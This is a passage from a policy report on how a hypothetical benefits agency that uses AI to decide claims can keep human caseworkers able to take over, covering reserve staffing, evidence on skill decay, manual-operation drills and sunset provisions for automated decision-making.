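An agency can give people a permanent share of the claims, or rotate staff between working with and without the AI. It can also train a *reserve workforce*, people who do other work but must take up the function when called, or keep a list of former staff to call back.

| Method | Recruitment | Training | Duty to serve | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
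| Permanent share | Ordinary hiring | Daily work | Part of the job | Same day | Managers shrink the team |
| Rotation | Staff who already use the AI | Regular weeks without it | Part of the job | Same day, but slower work | Busy offices skip the weeks without AI |
| Reserve workforce | Staff from other teams, or outsiders | A course, then refreshers | Contract or law | Days to weeks | Reservists are busy elsewhere |
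| Call-up list | Caseworkers who leave or retire | Past experience and a refresher | Usually none | Weeks | Too few return |

#### A permanent share or rotation

Suppose the agency draws a fifth of its claims at random and gives them to people who never use the AI. That is 2,000 claims a week, enough to occupy 80 caseworkers, and about 400 would be urgent. If the agency withdrew the system, the team could set aside its 1,600 routine claims and take over the other 1,600 urgent claims the same day. The draw should be random because a team that sees only difficult claims becomes slow at ordinary ones. A random draw also lets the agency continuously compare the AI's decisions with people's.

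This method needs 20 more permanent posts than the agency now has, and those posts are easy to cut when the AI is working well. Some claimants would also wait longer than others only because the draw sent their claims to a person. The agency should set the same deadline for both groups.

Rotation needs no new posts. If each of the 60 caseworkers spent one week in five without the AI, 12 would work unaided at any time and would decide about 300 claims a week. Every caseworker would get a little practice. Managers with a backlog will be tempted to cancel the unaided weeks, so the rota should be binding. The agency should also block access to the AI during those weeks, because staff may otherwise ask it for help with difficult files.

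#### Reserves with a legal duty

Armed forces have the longest experience with reserves. US military reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year. They must serve when called, and federal law requires their civilian employers to take them back afterwards. Recruitment can still fall short. The British army planned to have about 30,000 trained reservists by 2019 but had about 27,000.

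The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses reservists for civilian work such as registering disaster victims for aid. Their regular employers did not have to keep their jobs open until 2022, when Congress gave FEMA reservists the same protection as military reservists. GAO reported in 2023 that FEMA had begun the 2022 fiscal year with about 11,400 disaster staff, including reservists, which was 35% short of its target of 17,670.

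FEMA also cannot send people who are already working on another disaster. In September 2025, GAO reported that only 12% of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy at the start of that year's hurricane season.

#### The UK's surge team

The Surge and Rapid Response Team, based at the UK tax authority HMRC, does work much closer to benefit claims. It was set up after a backlog of passport applications in 2014, and Foster (2017) reports that it had recruited more than 300 apprentices within two years. The government's page *The Surge and Rapid Response Team (SRRT)* lists over 700 permanent civil servants, while Civil Service Careers, a recruitment site, lists about 800 in 11 hubs.

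Team members have no other job to leave, and their contracts allow the team to send them anywhere in the UK or abroad at short notice. Kyle (2025), the team's head, writes in *A Decade of Surge* that all members have security clearance and work in two junior grades. Clearance saves time, because an unvetted helper may wait weeks for access to tax records. The team has processed 12,890 applications to exempt dogs from the ban on XL Bullies and taken more than half a million calls about child benefit.

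These generalists still have to learn each new task. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, Border Force fully trained the team's staff before they went to Heathrow Airport in the summer of 2016, when the team sent the equivalent of 9 to 44 full-time staff a week. Passport control and dog exemptions follow fairly narrow procedures, but learning to assess irregular earnings for benefits would probably take longer.

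The team made 74 deployments to 17 departments in 2024–25, according to Civil Service Careers. That figure doesn't include how many people each department had requested, so outsiders can't tell whether the team sent as many as planned. The team ranks requests in four levels, with national or regional emergencies first, so a department with a less urgent need may have to wait.

*Smarter delivery of public services* (2025), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, examined the surge team, which is meant to be a last resort. Wired-Gov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee asked whether departments were using the team as a "get-out" clause, by building it into their plans instead of preparing for their own peaks in demand. The profession that runs the team accepted that departments should handle peaks better, and the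 committee recommended an analysis of who uses the team and why. An agency that names the surge team as its fallback should therefore have a written commitment that the team will supply a stated number of people.

HMRC also uses outside contractors to supply flexible capacity, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026).

#### Calling back former staff

Former caseworkers on a recall list would already know the work, but many might not return when called. The closest military equivalent is the US Individual Ready Reserve, made up of former soldiers who still owe years of service but usually do not train. USA Today reported in September 2004 that the army had ordered 1,662 of them to report to Fort Jackson, South Carolina, by 22 September, and that 1,038 (62%) had done so. The army could prosecute those who stayed away.

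A benefits agency might get a lower turnout because it could not threaten anyone with prosecution, or a higher one because it would be asking people to return to an office rather than go to war. Former staff may have moved away or found better jobs, as many of Canada's pay advisors did before Phoenix started. The agency should at least ask everyone on the list each year whether they would come back, and for how long. It could also turn the list into a reserve workforce by paying people a yearly retainer in return for a contractual duty to serve and a few days of practice.

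### How quickly unused skills fade

People who return to a task after a long break usually do it worse. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was then doing worse than 92% of people had done before the break. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks measured by speed. This is a concern for claims work, which is mental and requires accuracy.

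Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that earlier reviews of skill loss relied mainly on breaks of days or weeks, much shorter than those in real jobs. A later version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports, many of them on longer breaks. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of the gain in speed after 13 months.

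An agency should not apply those figures directly to caseworkers. The newer meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery or handling a weapon, and Tatel excluded tests in which people just described a procedure or recognised the right answer. The figures also measure how much people forget of a skill they learned in training. A caseworker with 20 years' experience may forget much less in six months. But benefit rules change every year, so even one who forgot nothing would return with outdated knowledge.

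Refresher training helps, but a short course may not be enough. Tatel cites research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore tank crews' skills.

### Doctors who worked with AI

A break from the work is an extreme case, because most of the agency's caseworkers would still handle claims every day with the AI's help. The most direct evidence on what happens to people who work this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer.

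Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The tool was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

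The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

#### Objections to the Polish study

The study was not randomised, so the decline may have had causes other than AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre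 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If so, lost skill explains only part of the decline or none of it.

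#### Newer studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance to test for lost skill. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI tool, while using it, and after losing access to it. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

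| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but this remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The results also don't rule out a modest loss, since the plausible range for experienced doctors ran from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher.

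A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

Evidence from other work is also mixed. Students who practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* cautions that this result depends on how the analysis accounts for the small number of groups in the experiment. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did much better during practice, but their later exam scores were not detectably different from those of students who had practised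 without AI.

The same paper points out that a person who does worse without a tool may have lost no skill and may lack only the tool's help. A caseworker could be slow after the AI is withdrawn because it also found the relevant documents. In that case, an ordinary search program would help more than retraining. To distinguish lost skill from a missing tool, the agency needs to know how well each caseworker did before automation, and it should record that while it still can.

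Together, the studies do not establish that using AI erodes the skills of experienced people who keep doing the work. They are less reassuring about caseworkers who stop making decisions altogether, because the doctors in all the studies still held the camera and decided what to remove.

### A simulation of doing 20% of the work unaided

Park and colleagues, whose modelling led them to predict a sharp loss of skill once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, also estimate how much unaided practice would be enough to maintain skill. They simulated 100 workers who used an AI at 90% of expert ability but had to do some of their tasks without it. They measured skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated 0.5 as the minimum for resilience.

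| Tasks done without AI | Skill that remains in the simulation |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

According to the paper's summary, a 20% practice requirement preserves 92% more capability than no requirement. That is correct (0.305 compared with 0.159), but workers in the simulation would still have lost most of their skill. Only the 40% requirement takes them past the researchers' minimum. The comparison also assumes that the AI is unavailable 5% of the time, so everyone gets a little practice even without a requirement.

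This result comes from a simulation with no real workers. Its equations assume that practice builds skill and that delegation destroys it, so the simulation cannot be evidence that either happens. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis that still needs long-term studies. Officials should not write 20% into a rule based on this result.

After the AI arrived, doctors at the Polish clinics still did 47% of their examinations without it, more than twice the proposed amount of practice. If the AI caused their decline, that much practice didn't prevent it, and if something else was responsible, the study gives no reason to think they needed a quota.

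An agency can avoid much of this uncertainty by concentrating the practice in fewer people. In the simulation, every worker does a fifth of their own tasks unaided. The benefits agency could instead give a fifth of all claims to 80 people who do nothing else. They would stay in full practice whatever the true rate of forgetting, and the agency would process the same number of claims by hand.

### How many caseworkers the agency needs

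The number of people the agency needs depends on how fast they work and how many turn up:

people needed = urgent claims a week ÷ (25 × productivity × share who come)

Productivity here means speed compared with a caseworker in full practice.

| Situation | Productivity | Share who come | People needed for 2,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in full practice and present | 100% | 100% | 80 |
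| Everyone out of practice | 70% | 100% | 115 |
| Out of practice, a tenth absent | 70% | 90% | 127 |
| Badly out of practice | 50% | 100% | 160 |
| Out of practice, with the army's 2004 turnout | 70% | 62% | 185 |

The 70% is an assumption. None of the studies measured caseworkers, so the agency has to find its own figure by having staff work without the AI and counting the claims they decide correctly. Measuring speed alone would be misleading, because someone who is out of practice may work at the old pace but make more mistakes.

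The agency already has 60 caseworkers. If they have only been checking the AI's decisions and work at 70% of full speed, they can decide 1,050 urgent claims a week, and the agency needs 55 reservists working at the same speed to decide the rest. If the agency has kept all 60 in full practice, they can decide 1,500, and it needs only 29 such reservists. With the army's turnout, the agency would need 88 names on its reserve list in the first case and 47 in the second, so keeping the permanent staff in practice cuts the reserve almost by half.

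Out-of-practice staff will speed up as they work, but the agency has to plan for their slower first weeks. Suppose it has only 80 people, who start at 70% of full speed and improve steadily until they reach it ten weeks later. They would decide an average of 1,700 urgent claims a week over that period, leaving about 3,000 waiting after ten weeks. From then on, the 80 could only keep pace with new claims, so the agency would need extra people to clear the backlog.

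Fifty-five people would be about 8% of the UK surge team. If four agencies used the same model and each asked for 55, they would need 220 people, nearly a third of the team, and most of the team may already be working elsewhere. An agency that shares a model with others should count only on people whom nobody else can claim.

### Training newcomers

These calculations assume that the people were once good at the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term *never-skilling* for when people don't develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. If 15% of the agency's 60 caseworkers leave each year, about 27 will remain after five years and 12 after ten. Their replacements will have learned the job by reviewing the AI's decisions. They may have the same title, pay and years of service as their predecessors without ever having decided a claim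 alone.

New caseworkers should learn to decide claims without the AI before they start using it. This is easiest where people handle a permanent share of the claims, because trainees then have real cases to work on and experienced colleagues to ask. A team of 80 that loses 15% of its members a year needs 12 new ones annually. If they take two years to learn the work, the agency will have 24 trainees at any time, on top of the 80. If it waits to hire them until the AI has been withdrawn, they won't be ready in time. Canada found this when recruits to its pay centre needed up to several years to learn the work.

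AI could do some of the teaching. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* cites a study in which people who practised with AI later wrote better without help. But it also describes an experiment in which medical trainees received advice from an AI that consistently made one kind of mistake. The trainees later repeated that mistake when they worked alone, although they were slightly more accurate on some other cases.

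If the benefits agency withdraws its system because the system misreads the rule on irregular earnings, caseworkers who learned the rule from it may make the same mistake when they take over. The agency should teach newcomers from the law itself and from tribunal decisions on appeals. Before trainees work alone, they should also decide archived claims from before automation without seeing the original outcomes, then discuss every difference with someone who knows the rules.

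An agency that has nobody left who can lead those discussions has to turn to officers who defend decisions at appeals, agencies that still decide similar claims by hand, or charities that help people apply. Retired caseworkers may be more useful as teachers than as temporary staff. Ten of them working at 70% of normal output would decide 175 claims a week, less than a tenth of the urgent ones. If each taught four recruits instead, the agency would eventually have 40 people who could decide 1,000 claims a week.

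## Drills in which staff work without the AI

The hypothetical benefits agency can have enough people on its staff and reserve lists and still not know whether they could decide 2,000 urgent claims a week. A *manual-operation drill* is a planned period in which staff work without the AI system, to test and maintain their ability to do so. Asking staff to rate their own skill is a poor substitute. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

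Drills are better at testing ability than at preserving it. Park and colleagues also simulated what happens when an AI at 90% of expert ability sometimes fails and people have to work without it. Skill settled at 0.127 on their scale if the AI never failed, 0.16 if it was unavailable 5% of the time, and 0.346 if it was unavailable 25% of the time. A one-week drill each year takes up only 2% of working time, which would preserve almost no skill even in this model. But a drill can show the agency whether its staff are getting enough regular unaided work.

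### From a discussion to a full withdrawal

Drills range from a meeting to a real shutdown of the AI. The agency should start with the least disruptive kind and fix the problems it finds before trying the next.

| Form | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise: managers talk through a withdrawal for an afternoon | Unclear powers, missing phone numbers, two teams counting on the same reservists | Whether anyone can decide a claim |
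| One announced day in one office | Whether staff can open the files, enter decisions and start payments without the AI | Pace after the first day, or whether reservists turn up |
| Several weeks on urgent claims, across the agency | Pace, errors, turnout, and how long staff take to speed up | How people react to a surprise, or how they handle the routine backlog |
| Unannounced full withdrawal for two days | The real restoration time, and connections that everyone had forgotten | Whether staff could keep going for months |

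Only the head of the agency, the duty officer and an outside auditor know the date of an unannounced drill. Everyone else finds out when the system stops. An agency that runs an unannounced drill before it has passed the longer announced one would be taking a reckless risk with its claimants.

### Designing the drill

The agency first decides why the AI has supposedly been withdrawn, because the reason determines which tools to switch off. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, staff may still use another company's chatbot. If the agency no longer trusts AI models, it has to block every AI tool, including those that search documents, summarise files and draft letters. Staff should also start with some half-finished claims, as they would in a real withdrawal.

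The length of a drill depends on what the agency wants to know. One day is enough to discover that staff can't print a payment form, but it takes several weeks to measure how long they need to reach full speed. Staff might know the month of an announced drill but not the date. Reservists should get the same notice as in a real call-up.

To protect claimants during a drill, the AI system can keep deciding the same claims in the background, where the participating staff cannot see its results. If a claim is still undecided after three working days, a safety manager issues the AI's decision. The manager can also postpone or stop the drill. *Flightpath Management* (2022), advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, leaves a similar judgement to the captain, who considers weather, traffic and the crew's condition before flying by hand. The safety manager should have to record a reason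 and set a new date, because otherwise a busy agency could postpone every drill.

Drills should include ordinary claims and some surprises. The FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure pilots' true skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave pilots a harder test in a simulator. They scored the pilots against fixed limits, such as staying within 300 feet of an assigned altitude. They also secretly disabled the warning system and then made instruments fail. A benefits agency could similarly plant invented claims with contradictory payslips that the AI would normally flag.

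The auditor and the legislature should receive the overall results of each drill, unedited by the managers responsible. Each person's scores should go only to that person and a trainer, because caseworkers will avoid drills if they expect punishment for slow or mistaken decisions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear showing up in flight-data monitoring.

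### Practice in other fields

#### Where practice helped

Aviation has the best evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared existing groups, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

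Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteer pilots and found their control of the aircraft mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. None of them ever practised navigating the older way to maintain their skills. The trouble with mental tasks is the more relevant finding for claims work.

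Neither study shows that official encouragement leads to more practice. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so. The FAA now advises airlines against fixed quotas for manual flying unless scientific evidence supports them.

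On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they also wiped computers and corrupted devices at substations so that operators could not restore power remotely. E&E News reports that crews drove to the substations and restored power within six hours using Soviet-era manual controls.

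Being able to work by hand clearly helped. The crews were also well practised, because ordinary equipment faults often sent them out to substations. But the published accounts mention no earlier drills, so they are evidence for frequent real work rather than for exercises. Manual work was also a limited substitute. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies, says the companies were still running under constraints after the power returned. The attackers also flooded a call centre with fake calls, so a drill should sometimes take away a second service, such as the phone lines.

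#### Where the benefit is only presumed

Hospitals often have to fall back on paper. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour computer failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit had prepared charts that staff could open offline or print from designated computers, and it kept the service going. However, staff took longer to find the cause because the hospital had no general continuity plan. The case supports preparing a plan, but it does not show whether rehearsing one helps.

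Longer outages did more damage. After a cyberattack in 2016, a hospital in Neuss, Germany, worked with pen, paper and fax, postponed high-risk procedures and was left with a backlog of handwritten records, according to *Cybersecurity of Hospitals*. *When all computers shut down* cites a 6% drop in admissions at the English hospitals infected in the week-long WannaCry attack. Admission numbers don't measure how safely staff treated patients, and Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, note that little is known about how to keep prescribing safe in psychiatric hospitals when electronic systems fail. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes regularly assessing what surgeons can do without AI, but reports no results from trying it.

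The US Navy's return to celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, shows how little training staff can get in working without electronic navigation. The Navy ended all fleet training in the method in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), and later worried that it had no backup if electronic systems failed. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, with three hours of "celestial familiarization" as part of a larger course.

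Ocean Navigator adds that students on this course did not learn to use a sextant, the instrument that measures the angles. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport received 26 hours of teaching that included sextant practice, and some academy students also practised on training vessels in the summer. None of the accounts reports whether graduates could find their position at sea. A benefits agency could also leave out practice if it only showed caseworkers slides about how to decide a claim.

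Government continuity exercises leave a similar gap. US federal agencies have for years practised moving essential work to other sites in an exercise called Eagle Horizon, but the public rarely learns how well they did. In 2016, a three-day UK exercise called Cygnus found that the country was not ready for a severe flu pandemic. The government published the report only in 2020, after Covid-19 had arrived, and by then it had still not acted on many of the recommendations.

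Financial supervisors go further by making tests compulsory. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test their plans for leaving suppliers of critical technology. UK supervisors expect plans for both an orderly exit and a sudden one. But a test need not include an actual transfer. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing gave the example of analysing the costs, resources and time a transfer would take, which is closer to a discussion exercise than to a drill. There seems to be no published evidence that tested plans have made real exits faster.

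### A four-week drill at the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency believes its 60 caseworkers are fully in practice. It also has 47 reservists, and expects 29 of them to come when called and to work at 70% of full speed. On those assumptions, the agency's staff could decide just over 2,000 urgent claims a week. The agency tests the assumptions with a four-week drill in which staff decide the urgent claims while the AI system continues to decide the 8,000 routine ones.

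The agency sets two pass marks in advance. Staff must decide 2,000 urgent claims every week, including the first. They must also have made no more than 12 serious errors in a random sample of 400 of their decisions, which specialists will check by deciding the same claims again. Before automation, caseworkers made serious errors in 2% of urgent claims. A team with the same error rate would pass the second test about 94% of the time, and a team with a 5% error rate would pass it about 4% of the time.

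| Week | Decided by staff | Handed to the AI after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,420 | 580 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,850 | 150 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 |

The specialists find 11 serious errors, so the staff pass on accuracy. But the staff don't reach the required output until the fourth week, so they fail on speed and therefore fail the drill.

Three reservists did not come, but they would have decided only about 50 more claims a week. Most of the shortfall came from slow work. In the first week, the 26 reservists and the caseworkers, 86 people in all, decided an average of 16.5 claims each, or 66% of full speed, so the caseworkers cannot have been in full practice. At that pace the agency would need about 121 people to decide 2,000 claims in the first week. It can recruit more reservists or have its caseworkers work without the AI more often, and then it has to repeat the drill.

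### Weighing the harm to claimants

The drill made 1,090 people with no money for food or rent wait three extra working days. It probably also led to more mistakes. If the AI makes serious errors in 0.1% of claims, it would have made about 7 in the 6,910 claims that staff decided. Based on the error rate in the sample, staff made about 190.

The agency can catch many of those mistakes before they affect anyone. Before a refusal goes out, the safety manager compares it with the AI's hidden decision, and a specialist settles any disagreement. The agency must still count errors using the caseworkers' original decisions, or the drill will overstate their accuracy.

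Delays are harder to avoid, so the agency has to compare them with the delays in a real withdrawal, when no AI could take over the late claims. With the same slow start, the queue of urgent claims would grow to 1,090. If staff then reached full speed, they would need until the twelfth week to clear it. Claimants would wait about 7,100 extra weeks in total, compared with about 650 in the drill. If the agency fixes the shortfall afterwards, the drill reduces expected waiting as long as the chance of a real withdrawal before the next drill is above about 9%.

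An agency that considers the risk lower can run a smaller drill. A drill with a tenth of the urgent claims would cause about a tenth of the delays and still measure how fast people work, but it would not test whether the whole reserve turns up. If any delay could be dangerous, such as when a child may be at risk, staff should work on copies of the cases while the normal decisions take effect.

### Signs of an empty drill

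Managers whose reputation depends on a drill's results can make the drill easy in many ways. The auditor can detect most of these methods by comparing the drill with ordinary weeks.

| How the drill becomes empty | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The office prepares in advance | Overtime rises and the queue shrinks just before the drill, and an unannounced repeat goes much worse |
| Managers choose the best volunteers | Participants have more experience and fewer past errors than their colleagues |
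| Managers choose easy claims | The claims have fewer documents and fewer changes in income than usual |
| Staff secretly use other AI tools | Letters share unusual wording, and some people work at full speed from the first hour |
| Failure has no consequences | The same fault appears in several reports, or the pass mark falls after a bad result |

Drawing both the staff and the claims at random removes two of these problems. Hidden AI use is harder to stop, because a caseworker can photograph a file with a personal phone. The auditor can plant claims that common AI tools get wrong in a known way. If several caseworkers make that mistake, they may have used such a tool, although they could also have learned the mistake from working with the AI system. Asking them to explain the decision in person should help show which happened.

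The agency should agree beforehand to a consequence for failing a drill. The simplest is that it may not cut any more caseworker posts or give the AI system more work until it passes a repeat drill. Managers who want to expand automation would then have a reason to fix the fallback. They would also have a stronger reason to rig the drill, so the auditor, not the agency, should choose the date, the staff and the claims.

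## Sunset provisions and compulsory reviews

A *sunset provision* sets a date on which an authority or programme ends unless someone renews it. For the hypothetical benefits agency, this would oblige someone to reconsider whether AI should be deciding claims at all. A failed drill can stop the agency from cutting more posts, but it does not force that review. Legislatures often use sunset dates. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that most laws the US Congress passes limit their own duration.

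### What expires, and when

| What expires | Who must renew it | What ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to automate decisions | The legislature | Any AI system's power to decide claims | An unrelated dispute can block renewal |
| The contract | The agency | One supplier's service | The agency can buy another AI system without wider debate |
| The funding | The legislature, in the budget | Payment for the system | The same cut may remove the money for the fallback |

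The legal authority to use AI is usually the best place for a sunset clause, because its expiry raises the question of whether to use AI at all, while the end of a contract may only lead the agency to look for another supplier. The contract should let the agency leave without penalty if the authority lapses.

Texas typically renews an agency for another 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025). That is too long for a new AI system, because at a staff turnover of 15% a year, only about nine of the benefits agency's 60 caseworkers would remain after 12 years, compared with 37 after three. One year would be too short, because states need time to prepare a review. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982), a survey for the campaign group Common Cause, found that they began planning 18 months before the expiry date on average. With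 a three-year term, planning would start after 18 months of results.

Someone outside the agency should have to approve the renewal of a delegation. The yearly waivers under the US memorandum M-25-21 do not meet this standard, because the agency's own chief AI officer renews them.

The law must also specify what happens if nobody acts. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, regulation that the legislature fails to renew enters a one-year wind-up period. A year would be long enough for the benefits agency to replace its supplier, but new caseworkers may need two years to learn the work. The agency would therefore need a working fallback before the wind-up began, and claimants' right to benefits would have to continue throughout the wind-up.

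### Expiry compared with a review

A compulsory review also has a deadline and requires evidence, but the system keeps running unless a majority of the legislature votes to stop it. Under a sunset provision, the system ends unless a majority votes to keep it. This difference matters most when the legislature is deadlocked or busy, because a review can then leave a faulty system running for years, while a sunset can end a good one that the legislature didn't get around to renewing.

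Texas uses both sunset provisions and compulsory reviews. A bill before the Texas Legislature describes the state's judicial conduct commission as subject to review but not to abolition. The Sunset Advisory Commission (2025) reports that nine of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25 could not be abolished through the process.

### The record in the US states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982 (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*). The laws applied mainly to regulators, such as boards that license a profession. Stephens counted nearly 1,500 reviews since 1976. States ended almost one in five of the agencies reviewed, changed one in three, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change.

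Those figures are weak evidence of whether a state would end an essential service, because some of the agencies had already stopped working. In Mississippi, only one of the 16 agencies due for review in 1980 was still functioning. Common Cause had also campaigned for sunset laws, so it had an interest in a favourable account.

Later results vary with what states choose to review. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 reviews from 11 states, of which 104 (21%) ended the board or law under review. Without Ohio, which reviews many small boards and committees, the share was about 11%. The paper also cites research that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

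Texas has one of the longest-running programmes. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the number of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985. In 2001 it claimed $42.50 per dollar. The commission produces these estimates itself and may have changed its method. But a falling return would fit the argument in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that early reviews dealt with the least useful agencies and later ones became routine.

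#### Why states gave up

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. McMurtry cites a study that attributes this to the cost and time of reviews, lobbying, low public participation and disappointment at how few agencies were abolished. In a 2001 survey, 16 states reported that their sunset process had ended or become inactive, and half of those had replaced it with another kind of review. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* lists South Dakota's 1979 suspension among the earliest.

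North Carolina repealed automatic termination in 1981, just as reviews of the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors were due. Stephens reports that both professions disliked the reviewers' recommendations and lobbied hard. Legislators also complained about the cost. In a third of the states she surveyed, officials heard only from licensed professionals about sunset reviews. At a hearing on the benefits agency's system, the supplier would certainly attend, but claimants the system had wrongly refused might not know about the hearing. Reviewers should therefore contact people who have won appeals.

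Too many expiry dates can make reviews meaningless. In 1977, Alabama's lower house voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. If each of the US government's 445 high-impact uses of AI needed renewal every three years, Congress would face about 148 decisions a year. The states in the 1982 survey reviewed a median of ten agencies and spent a median of 500 hours on each review. At that rate, 148 reviews a year would occupy more than 40 full-time staff. A legislature could reserve expiry dates for functions that would be hard to take back, and consider similar systems together.

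### The objection that renewal is automatic

If an AI system decides every claim and nobody else can, letting its authority lapse would leave families without rent money. Legislators will therefore renew it whatever the review finds. Managers who expect this have little reason to pay for a fallback, since the system is harder to end without one. The sunset date may also make the delegation look more accountable than it is. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* quotes a scholar who argues that sunset provisions on security powers help to entrench them.

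Defenders can reply that a deadline produces evidence and improvements even when renewal is certain. A third of the states in the 1982 survey had seen agencies correct problems before a review began. In Texas, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. Renewal isn't universal either. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2017), a study of Israeli legislation found that most temporary laws had expired, though some may no longer have been needed.

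#### Two agencies in Texas

In 2009, the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill to renew the state's transport department. The Texas Comptroller reports that legislators had to hold a short special session to keep it going. Texas still needed someone to run its roads, so the threat to end the department wasn't credible.

The Texas Lottery Commission ended in 2025 after reviewers found it too passive in critical functions and legislators declined to pass its renewal bill. Legislators could let the commission end without stopping the games because a separate law transferred the lottery and charity bingo to the state's licensing department.

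#### US surveillance powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress gave it an expiry date in 2008 and a new one at each renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, Congress has generally used these renewals to amend the law.

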